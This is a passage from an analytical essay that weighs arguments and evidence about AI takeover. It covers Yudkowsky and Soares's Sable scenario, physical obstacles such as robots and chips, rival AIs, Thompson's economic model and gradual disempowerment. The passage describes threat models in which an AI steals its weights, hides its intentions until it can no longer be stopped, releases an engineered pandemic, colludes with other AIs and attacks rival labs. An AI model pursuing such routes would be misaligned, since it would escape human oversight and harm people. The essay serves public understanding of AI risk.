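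Some military AI laboratories remain out of reach because their networks have no outside connections. Sable also needs people to maintain its data centres, so it can't kill everyone yet. It arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes a mild illness and, about a month later, cancer. Only AI can design treatments quickly enough. After six months a tenth of humanity is dead, every suitable chip is running Sable's public version, and robots are taking over the work of the dead. Three years after the overnight run, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely. It becomes superintelligent, invents self-replicating molecular machines within about a week, and no longer needs people.

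Yudkowsky and Soares offer alternatives at several points in their story. Sable might steal its weights with help from corporate spies, by hacking, or by hiding them in legitimate transfers. It might pay for its chips with money from cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud or blackmail. It might gain access to laboratories by bribing researchers, funding its own labs, or encouraging other people to automate theirs. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the overnight run almost straight to superintelligence.

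Alternative routes help Sable most where the task is digital or where money can buy access. The middle of the story depends much more on a single plan: a disease that must spread worldwide, spare enough workers to keep the power on, and make people trust AI more. If that plan fails or someone traces it to Sable, Sable still depends on humans, who now have strong reason to fight it. The jump to superintelligence avoids this weakness only if molecular machines can be built in a week.

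In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander objects to a different part of the story. He thinks the technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips is an unjustified assumption, and that it conveniently turns one AI from safe to dangerous overnight. He also finds the hacking and the plague unnecessary. In AI 2027, a scenario he worked on, people gradually give a misaligned AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense. If he is right, people would have given Sable the power it spends three years taking by trickery, which would make the story less believable but strengthen the convergence claim.

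### Positions that intelligence cannot win

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that even a superintelligent AI can't win from every starting position. He compares taking over the world to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can pass. If an AI a hundred times smarter than humans at every kind of problem plays chess with only a king and pawns, even a casual player can beat it by trading pieces. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks, a great human player with a 30-second head start would probably beat the AI consistently, because the game wouldn't run any faster even if the AI thought a hundred times faster.

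Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent starts with whatever it has and must defeat every nation without dying. He likens this to starting StarCraft with a single worker against an opponent whose bases cover the map. He argues that humanity is too large and too chaotic for one mind to beat, and asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather.

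One reader argued that an AI wouldn't need to predict events if its plan worked however they turned out, but still thought it would do better to find a safe niche than to take the enormous risks of conquest. Another expected people to give up control by letting AI make more and more of their decisions, until they were as helpless without it as they now are without electricity and would lose whatever they did.

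Hoel is right that some positions are unwinnable. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage makes them so, and odds games in chess suggest that people guess badly, since even a careful estimate of a queen's value against Leela was wrong by hundreds of rating points. His argument is strongest against an AI that starts alone with almost nothing, and much weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which start inside the companies, factories and armies they would need to control.

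### Small groups that took power

Defenders of the convergence claim often point out that small groups of humans have conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks took Petrograd by occupying its bridges, railway stations and telephone exchange. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India.

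In each case the small group won largely by using local people. Most of the army that besieged the Aztec capital was indigenous, Pizarro exploited an Inca civil war, and most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. A population's size therefore doesn't protect it if an outsider can turn one part of it against another. An AI with money, allies and control of communications might do the same.

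Small groups have conquered much larger populations, as the Spanish did in Mexico and the British did in India, but people remember these cases because they succeeded. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB commanded the army and the secret police, yet their coup collapsed within three days. The successful conquerors also had advantages that an AI might not have. Smallpox killed a large share of the Aztecs, and Spanish soldiers could live on local food, whereas an AI might need a semiconductor industry to survive. None of these groups took over the whole world, and British rule in India ended in 1947. The precedents are good evidence that a few can defeat many, but they are little help in judging whether such a victory could be global or permanent.

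### Time for experiments

An AI that relies on new technology has to find out what works. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humans might not produce technology a thousand times faster. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times faster. No car could cut the trip to less than the hour spent in the shop.

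They argue that an AI could also reduce the time it spends on tests. It might replace some tests with simulation, as developers already do when they train AIs to control robots, or notice that old data already contain the answer. It might run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several into one, and do the extra thinking needed to untangle the results. If it had ten good guesses about how something worked, it might over-engineer a device to function whichever guess was right.

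Their real examples vary in strength. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods. This shows how much better tools can help, but those tools took over a decade to arrive. Einstein completed his theory of general relativity in 1915, and its famous test had to wait for an eclipse in 1919. Careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But a compact law of physics is an unusually favourable case. In chemistry, the most accurate simulations are too slow for many reactions, and chemists use experiments to tune the faster ones.

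Some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility in *Can AI Solve Science?* He expects AI to find new areas with shortcuts, but thinks some areas will always lack them. Over-engineering to cover several guesses also helps only if one of them is correct.

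Experiments will therefore slow an AI down, perhaps a lot. The delay will stop it only if something else happens in the meantime, such as people discovering its plan or a rival acting first.

### Chaotic systems

*Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, gives a more careful version of Hoel's question about the weather. It explains that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so after about ten days weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual climate. Better instruments help only a little. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise add only ten days to the forecast, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Even a superintelligence couldn't remove all the uncertainty, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting conditions.

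Heninger and Johnson think some important human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over people. That would weaken persuasion most, because a plan might depend on one person acting in a particular way months later.

Several readers replied that intelligence is for steering as well as predicting. A good pinball player can't forecast the ball's path a minute ahead but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Advertisers and fraudsters influence people without predicting their every thought, and an AI could likewise keep checking on its allies and adjusting what it told them. But this works only while the AI stays in contact. One reader suggested that if an AI has to keep intervening, a nature retreat might be enough to clear someone's mind of its influence. Frequent contact also leaves more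 evidence for investigators to find, so an AI that has to work in secret is less free to make these adjustments.

### Secrecy and patience

An AI has to hide its intentions for as long as people could still stop it. This is a problem for every route that involves acquiring something large, because chip factories and power stations are hard to conceal. Karnofsky answers that the AIs could leave the buildings in plain view and hide their purpose. If a company owned by human allies builds a data centre, neighbours see an ordinary business. Even if officials became suspicious, they might not agree on how serious the threat was until the AIs were strong enough to do serious damage to anyone who attacked them.

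Patience would help an AI with nearly every obstacle. An AI that behaved well for ten years could let people build the robots, automate the laboratories and connect everything to it, and then turn on them with little left to do. But waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developers might retrain or replace it, people might learn how to detect its real goals, and, as Sotala points out, another AI might act first. Patience suits an AI best if its goals are long-term, its successors share them, and it has no serious rivals.

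### Hands, power and chips

Every AI needs electricity and working chips, and at present people supply both. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. She calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair power stations, data centres and the robots that did the repairs. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them and put up new buildings. Eventually they would have to invent substitutes for whatever ran out.

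She thinks this might happen within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because they have bad brains, which AI progress will improve. Lee thinks their bodies are bad too. A human hand is full of touch sensors, heals when cut and works for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs while people do the rest, including work at a mine in Chile and up a telephone pole. But he grants that cheap, reliable robots with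 poor hands could do a great deal if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

Lack of practical knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover much of it by trial and error. She also thinks AIs might bypass robots by directing research into tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

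A takeover may not require full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with willing or coerced helpers, perhaps wearing cameras and earpieces so that it could direct them. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would need far more than a thousand people and hopes they would refuse.

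An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against extinction than against disempowerment. Cotra says that an AI that killed everyone while it still needed them would destroy itself, but she finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep robust control while people still did the key physical jobs. Power station workers could still bring the AI down, but only if they understood their position and could act together before it punished or replaced them.

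### Robots and laboratories in 2026

The number of humanoid robots is growing fast. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Shipments in the first half were up nearly 300 per cent on a year earlier, though counts for that period differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide and another firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

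At 16,000 a quarter, the world makes about 64,000 humanoids a year. Reaching 100 million a year would take almost eleven doublings, or about eleven years if output doubles annually and between five and six if it keeps quadrupling. Single firms can grow faster. Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that the Chinese company PrimeBOT took its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks. At that pace it would make about 32,000 a quarter, twice Counterpoint's worldwide count for the third quarter. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in California in October 2026 and may ship some to customers in 2027, according to Owens (2026) in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

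Few of these machines replace the workers an AI would need. In the first half of 2026, over 60 per cent of humanoids were for entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to Counterpoint's breakdown in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). About another 19 per cent were for guiding visitors and serving shoppers, 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehousing. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO agreed to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). So factories can already make robots quickly, but robots that can do a worker's job are arriving much more slowly, which fits Lee's expectations better than Cotra's. PrimeBOT's growth suggests that this could change quickly once the robots are good enough.

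Laboratories have changed more. In October 2026, Google described AI agents that design molecules, run experiments on liquid-handling robots, read the results and revise their plans (张, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, 2026). In one experiment with the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but control tests it added showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. It changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. The system is still a prototype, and scientists check its plans and supervise the robots. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot scientist forms hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments to test them and learns from the results (Chalmers, *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter*, 2026).

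*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Toronto, describes AI agents that extend the laboratory itself. The agents build a virtual copy of the equipment, write the software to control it and teach the robots new skills. They ran an experiment with 19 robotic stages and 96 small reaction vessels to make quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. Researchers chose the goal and approved the plans.

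These systems make experiments less of an obstacle by removing much of the human labour between tests. They can't speed up the chemistry, so the quantum dots still spent eight hours at 60 °C. People also keep the machines running, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. Automation may make secrecy harder for now, since Google's system keeps video and a log of every action for researchers to review. This protects against secret work only as long as somebody reads the logs and an AI can't alter them.

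### Which obstacles block which routes

The need for human labour in laboratories is weakening faster than any other shared obstacle. The need for human labour in factories, mines and power stations is weakening much more slowly, although robot production is growing quickly enough that this may not last. Chaos will remain an obstacle whatever anyone builds, but it mostly affects plans that depend on long forecasts.

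The table rates each obstacle for an AI that doesn't yet have a safe base of its own. A "major" obstacle could stop a route by itself while it lasted, and a "minor" one would mostly slow the AI down. The shortage of robots hinders the wealth and persuasion routes least, because they let an AI get people to do physical work for it. Human control of electricity and chip supplies affects all five routes, so they are far from independent, and people who kept firm control of those supplies could block them all at once. An AI could get past this obstacle by building its own supplies or by gaining control over the people who run the existing ones.

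| Route | What it requires | Time for experiments | Too few robots | Need for secrecy | Human-run power and chips | Limits on forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior technology | Scientific skill, a laboratory, materials | Major | Major | Major | Major | Minor |
| Control of computer systems | Network access, security flaws | Minor | Major | Major | Major | Minor |
| Wealth | Something to sell, a way to hold property | Minor | Minor | Minor | Major | Minor |
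| Persuasion and allies | Contact with people, insight into them | Minor | Minor | Major | Major | Major |
| Numbers | A great deal of computing power | Minor | Major | Major | Major | Minor |

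## Human defences and rival AIs

Humanity may be better placed against a superintelligence than a person is against the chess engine Stockfish. The chess player faces one stronger opponent and cannot improve much before the game ends. But people supply the electricity and chips that every route to takeover needs, and they may have years of warning. They may also have many other AIs to help them by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

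### A world that reacts

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) points out how little anyone does in the story of Sable. Galvanic runs no real safety tests, hundreds of companies adopt the model just as uncritically, and there are no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but always blame human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world where AI has reached Sable's level, because people may by then have lived through mass job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism.

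He also treats the obstacles Sable faced as places where people could put defences. More cautious researchers might have taken Sable's unreadable reasoning as a warning. Better security might have stopped it from stealing its weights, and better-guarded laboratories might have stopped the pandemic. Companies could use cheap, fast models to check a more capable AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice.

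Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page of the book's supplement. If American laboratories refused to make dangerous DNA, an AI might pay a foreign laboratory to make it, or disguise the order. If people blocked that route too, the AI could found a religion, or buy robots and build a secret laboratory. An AI capable of securing the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. They conclude that, realistically, people can stop a rogue superintelligence only before it exists.

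This is a good reply about a superintelligence, but Sable takes three years to become one. During those years, even an imperfect defence could help by slowing Sable down or exposing it. For example, founding a religion takes longer than ordering DNA, and more people would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that extra time can matter, but only if humanity uses it to change course.

Governments might also act before a superintelligence exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Such a threat could restrain a government that feared losing its data centres but would do little against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. Some people in the industry also want more restraint. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in 2026 that about 1,337 employees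 had asked the US to help them pace AI progress. Their request suggests that the danger has not gone unnoticed, though it doesn't show that anyone will slow down.

### Whether there is a sharp threshold

How well people can prepare depends on how much the AIs they can safely study resemble the first one that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in Asterisk, argues that this claim depends on *fast takeoff*, a rapid, sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability at most or all intellectual tasks. She complains that their book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can learn from earlier systems and will have more than one try. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time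 between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier observes that they have spent plenty of time there.

Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to win. Another critic is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after powerful AIs have been in use for years and researchers have seen many of them misbehave. To justify the book's unqualified title, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that these differences wouldn't change the outcome, and this critic thinks they say almost nothing about that.

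Yudkowsky and Soares do expect a gap. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, also in the supplement, they compare two nuclear chain reactions, one producing 0.98 new neutrons for each old one and the other 1.02. Despite this small difference, the first dies out and the second explodes. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the first would have about 133 after a hundred generations and the second about 7,200. They think a similar boundary separates humans from chimpanzees, and probably today's AIs from ones that could develop their own technologies.

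The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction shows that a small difference can matter enormously, but not that people would have no time to react. If each generation of neutrons is 1.02 times as large as the last, their number takes about 35 generations to double, so the time available to react depends on how long a generation lasts. Similarly, an AI could cross an important threshold and still need months to exploit it.

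Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't require a gap, and Yudkowsky said the same about fast takeoff in response to an earlier version of Collier's review. Collier disagrees, because she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain unless there is a radical discontinuity. But another page of the supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives an argument that works even if progress is smooth. In its example, you test whether your colleague Bob would be a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that can't take over knows that it can't. Developers could try to trick it into thinking it can, but this works only if the AI is easy enough to fool. However smoothly AI improves, at some point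 it will have a real chance to take over.

AIs that misjudge their chances may attempt a takeover and fail, and the more slowly AI improves, the more of these failures people will see before an attempt succeeds. But slower progress wouldn't help people distinguish a loyal AI from one waiting for a better chance, because both would behave well in the meantime. To tell them apart, people would need a way to read an AI's goals directly, and they would have to trust that the method still worked on its more capable successors.

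The AI researcher Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if given one attempt to align GPT-4 without having seen it or anything like it. After a few years of trial and error on earlier language models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. This supports Collier's view that studying weaker systems is useful, but it is poor evidence about Bob's problem because GPT-4 was never in a position to take over the world.

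### How far ahead one AI could get

Even if one AI did cross a threshold, it might have rivals. Kraus suggests that billions of highly capable AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence emerges, and that they might resist any one agent's attempt to take over. A commenter on the essay *The Bullseye Framework* similarly argues that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of human and AI agents to gain control of the world. The commenter thinks this is extremely unlikely because specialists do better at their own tasks.

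Beren's essay compares a world under one dominant AI with a world of many roughly equal ones, and asks what would decide between them. The leader needs to improve itself quickly compared with the size of its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead. If its abilities double every three months, it is four times as capable as its nearest rival, and it stays four times ahead if the rival improves at the same rate. If they double every week, it gets 26 doublings before the rival starts, and is about 67 million times as capable. ("Capability" has no such simple unit, but the example shows why the speed matters so much.)

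Beren leans weakly against the view that an AI would improve itself quickly. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, and companies take months or years to obtain more chips and electricity. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further improvement in a model's training score takes a much larger increase in resources. But Beren accepts that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around it much faster.

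The leader would also have to turn its lead into power before anyone caught up. Beren thinks the quickest way would be a cyberattack on rival laboratories that deleted their models or planted bugs too subtle for them to find. A biological attack might take weeks to months to prepare. Winning political influence or buying up the market would probably take too long if the lead was only a few months. Close competition could therefore obstruct the wealth and persuasion routes, which a lone AI could follow slowly.

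The number of agents can be misleading, though, because millions of copies of one model might share its goals and its faults. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on AI 2027, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that there might be only a handful of superintelligent systems, which would effectively control everything. If a billion agents ran on ten models, they would count as at most ten potential allies against a takeover, and possibly fewer if all ten developers had made the same mistake in training.

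### Bargains between AIs

Rival AIs could also reach an agreement at humanity's expense. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humans could not take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. The blog Bayesian Investor compares this to a constitution whose checks and balances apply only among the AIs, which might restrain one another well and still treat humans as an unchecked government would.

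Human rivals have cooperated at the expense of weaker groups. In 1884 and 1885, European powers met in Berlin to agree rules for claiming African territory, and invited no African ruler. They continued to distrust one another, and when they went to war in 1914, Germany's African colonies passed to its enemies rather than to Africans.

Rival AIs might include people in a bargain if people could do damage by resisting or had something to offer. For example, if two equally strong AIs are competing for resources worth 100 and a war would destroy 20, each expects to get 40 from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives them 50 each. If people could destroy 10 by resisting, the AIs would gain by offering them any amount below 10 to cooperate. If people could destroy nothing and had nothing to offer, selfish AIs would have no reason to give them anything.

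The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic, arguing that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals usually end up helping one another, avoiding conflict or ignoring one another, and that none of these outcomes is catastrophic. But every agent it describes is powerful, so it gives more reason to expect that twenty superintelligences would avoid destroying one another than that they would spare a much weaker party.

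Collusion would be difficult and risky for the AIs too. They would have to find one another, agree on terms and keep the plan secret from people who might still be able to switch them off. Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. Suppose a plot needs 500 different AIs, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that none does is less than 1 per cent. If the 500 are instead copies of one model and all make the same choice, with a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none does is 99 per cent. A report would help only if people believed it and acted on it in time.

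Current models seem to lack a natural loyalty to one another. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, describes a model that identified how cooperating would benefit its own task, and takes this as a sign that models don't by default treat other instances' tasks as their own. This is mildly reassuring about present systems but weaker evidence about superintelligences, which could cooperate without loyalty, out of self-interest, as rival companies do when they fix prices.

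Yudkowsky and Soares add that a scheme to have superintelligences police one another would itself have to work the first time. People could rehearse it with weaker AIs, but they would face the same problem as the people testing Bob.

### An economic model of a stronger AI

If selfish AIs share only with those who can offer or withhold something, humanity's prospects depend on what humans can offer or withhold. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) studies four cases, each leaving humans weaker than the last. A superintelligence wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or take it. Both sides do whatever serves them best and know what the other can do. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but made-up numbers are easier to follow.

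In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity or internet access. Suppose the AI gains 10 from unpunished theft and 6 from trade, and loses 5 if people punish it. It will trade if it expects punishment, which it should if punishing a theft would harm people less than the theft itself. If they lose 8 from a theft and 3 from punishing it, the threat is credible, but if they lose 12 from punishing it, they will let the theft go and the AI will steal. When the threat works, humans do as well as they can in this model, because the AI pays the market price. They would still tolerate thefts too small to be worth punishing. The model has only one round, so it doesn't cover an AI that gains power through a long series of such thefts.

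In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas, and humans can move some of their production there. If the AI takes everything, it gets 10 this year, but only 2 a year afterwards because people leave. If it skims, taking little enough that they stay, it gets 6 every year. In general, it prefers to skim when

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything, *s* is its yearly income afterwards and *T* is its yearly income from skimming. The discount factor δ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. With these numbers, δ × 8 must be at least 4, so the AI skims if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Humans lose some of their output every year but avoid ruin. This requires that they can move, that at least one rival would take less, and that the AIs neither rob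 one another nor collude.

In the third case, a single AI rules and people cannot escape. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' prosperity. The AI chooses between taking everything and taxing, and the same inequality applies. If it took everything, its later income would fall because people would have less reason to produce, and perhaps less equipment to produce with. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient, and therefore to tax. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals could backfire, though others recommend such goals because they would make an AI less likely to seek power. Both could be right, since short-term goals might discourage an AI from taking power but make it a worse ruler if it got power anyway.

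In the last case, the AI has one chance to take something and no stake in humanity's future. Thompson adapts it from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only what they need to live, there is little worth stealing, and the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If the zinc is worth 6 to the AI when it arrives, and ignoring humans and using its time elsewhere is worth 3, the AI will pay if it values later zinc at least half as much as zinc today. Otherwise it leaves people living at subsistence.

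| Case | What restrains the AI | If the restraint works | If it fails | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sanctions | Punishment | It trades at market prices | It steals, and humans let it | Humans, if the threat is credible |
| Rival AIs | Humans can leave | It skims | It takes everything, and some humans flee to a rival that takes less | The AIs |
| One ruler with a stake | Future human output | It taxes | It takes everything, year after year | The AI |
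| One chance, no stake | Humans can stop producing a surplus | It pays in advance | It ignores humans, who live at subsistence | The AI |

Thompson says human welfare gets worse with each case, but the payoffs don't quite fit this. Humans who receive advance payment in the last case get the same payoff as those who trade freely in the first, and a higher one than those who pay a tax. The general conclusion is that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can't punish the AI, humans can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to protect its future income.

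The model is more useful as an argument against extinction than against disempowerment. Thompson counts humans as avoiding catastrophe in the third case, where they live permanently at the mercy of a ruler they can't remove. He says the same logic covers slavery, because a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy enough to work. The convergence claim counts both outcomes as disempowerment.

Even the argument against extinction assumes that humans will keep producing something the AI wants and can't get more easily without them. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than humans at making zinc but still leave the job to them and spend its time on engineering problems only it can solve. A reader discussing *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein's case for peace through trade, objected that some other algorithm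 would probably be more efficient at any particular task, so humans would survive only through benevolence. An AI can also seize the mine, even if it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. Thompson suggests that humans might bribe a self-sufficient AI to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing they had.

Patience may not protect people either if the AI can earn a high return on what it takes. Suppose it could invest stolen zinc in factories and triple its resources every year. One unit next year would be worth only a third of a unit today, however long the AI expected to live. In the example above, δ would be 1/3, and 8/3 is less than 4, so the AI would take everything at once.

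### When rivalry protects people

Rivalry among AIs protects people best when some of the AIs are aligned with humans. Beren compares a rogue AI to a criminal in a mostly cooperative society, who can do harm but rarely takes over. The comparison holds if aligned AIs control enough resources, if they don't share the rogue's faults, and if attack isn't much easier than defence. If ten AIs had equal resources and nine were aligned, the nine could probably contain the tenth in a contest of hacking and patching. They might not if the tenth could release a pathogen faster than they could develop a vaccine. The nine would also have to stay aligned, and Beren worries that competition would favour AIs that spent less effort on helping humans.

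If none of the AIs is aligned, people can still gain from rivalry as long as the AIs need them. An AI that relied on human technicians might offer them better terms than its rival did, and might expose the rival's plans to win their support. People could use the time while they are still needed to keep or regain control of power stations and chip factories. If they didn't, their position would weaken as robots replaced the technicians or the AIs agreed to stop competing for them. Rivalry could also make this time more dangerous, since AIs might attack before they were ready because they feared one another, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs".

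If one AI gains a large enough lead, its rivals no longer matter, and a closer race would only have changed which AI won. But an AI takeover doesn't need a single winner. Twenty misaligned superintelligences might spend centuries preventing one another from ruling alone while together holding all the power.

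## Disempowerment without a decisive attack

People might lose control of the future without anyone attacking them. They could hand AI one job after another, each for a good reason, and later find they couldn't take them back. Anyone who argues that this would disempower humanity has to explain how AI gaining power leads to people losing it. Bales thinks the literature has neglected this step.

### How AI could gain power while people keep theirs

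One argument is that power is zero-sum, so whatever AI gains, humans lose. Bales replies that this conflates two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and *power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients gain years of life. An AI that invented a better mining technique could leave more metal for everybody, and one that hired people would get their labour while they got wages. Even power-over can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and what positions they play, but they consent and their careers benefit.

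Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination.** AI has illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation.** People lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Permanent disenfranchisement is closest to what the convergence claim predicts, and it could happen without incapacitation. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth and living well on it while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those humans would have no say in most of what happened, though he leaves open whether to call them disempowered.

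He then lists what would make radical disempowerment likely. Some AIs would have to pursue goals that people couldn't adequately control and that gave them reasons to seek power. They would also have to be well placed to get it, by being more capable and more numerous than humans and by receiving a great deal of power from people voluntarily. Four further conditions connect their gain to our loss:

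1. **Some of their goals are broad**, covering long periods and large scales. An AI that only wants to give good advice on a share trade within the next minute has little use for running civilisation.
2. **Their abilities fall in a "Goldilocks zone".** They are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Much stronger AIs might have no reason to control anyone.
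3. **Force works better than trade** for getting people's labour and preventing their interference.
4. **They acquire power in ways that deprive people**, such as by taking farmland instead of inventing a way to grow more food.

Radical disempowerment doesn't require all four conditions. An AI that took all the farmland would incapacitate people without giving them any orders, so the second and third wouldn't matter. Bales concludes that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative.

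Bales mentions in a footnote that many AIs with modest needs might together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field. He leaves this possibility aside because modelling it would take another paper.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how people could lose power gradually. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. AI could remove the second protection and weaken the first, even if no AI schemed against anybody and each did the job its owner gave it.

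In the economy, the protection comes from wages. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and the customer earns money by working too. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output went to pay for labour. If AI did the work, that income would stop by default. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and people who expected AI to take over a profession would stop training for it. Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

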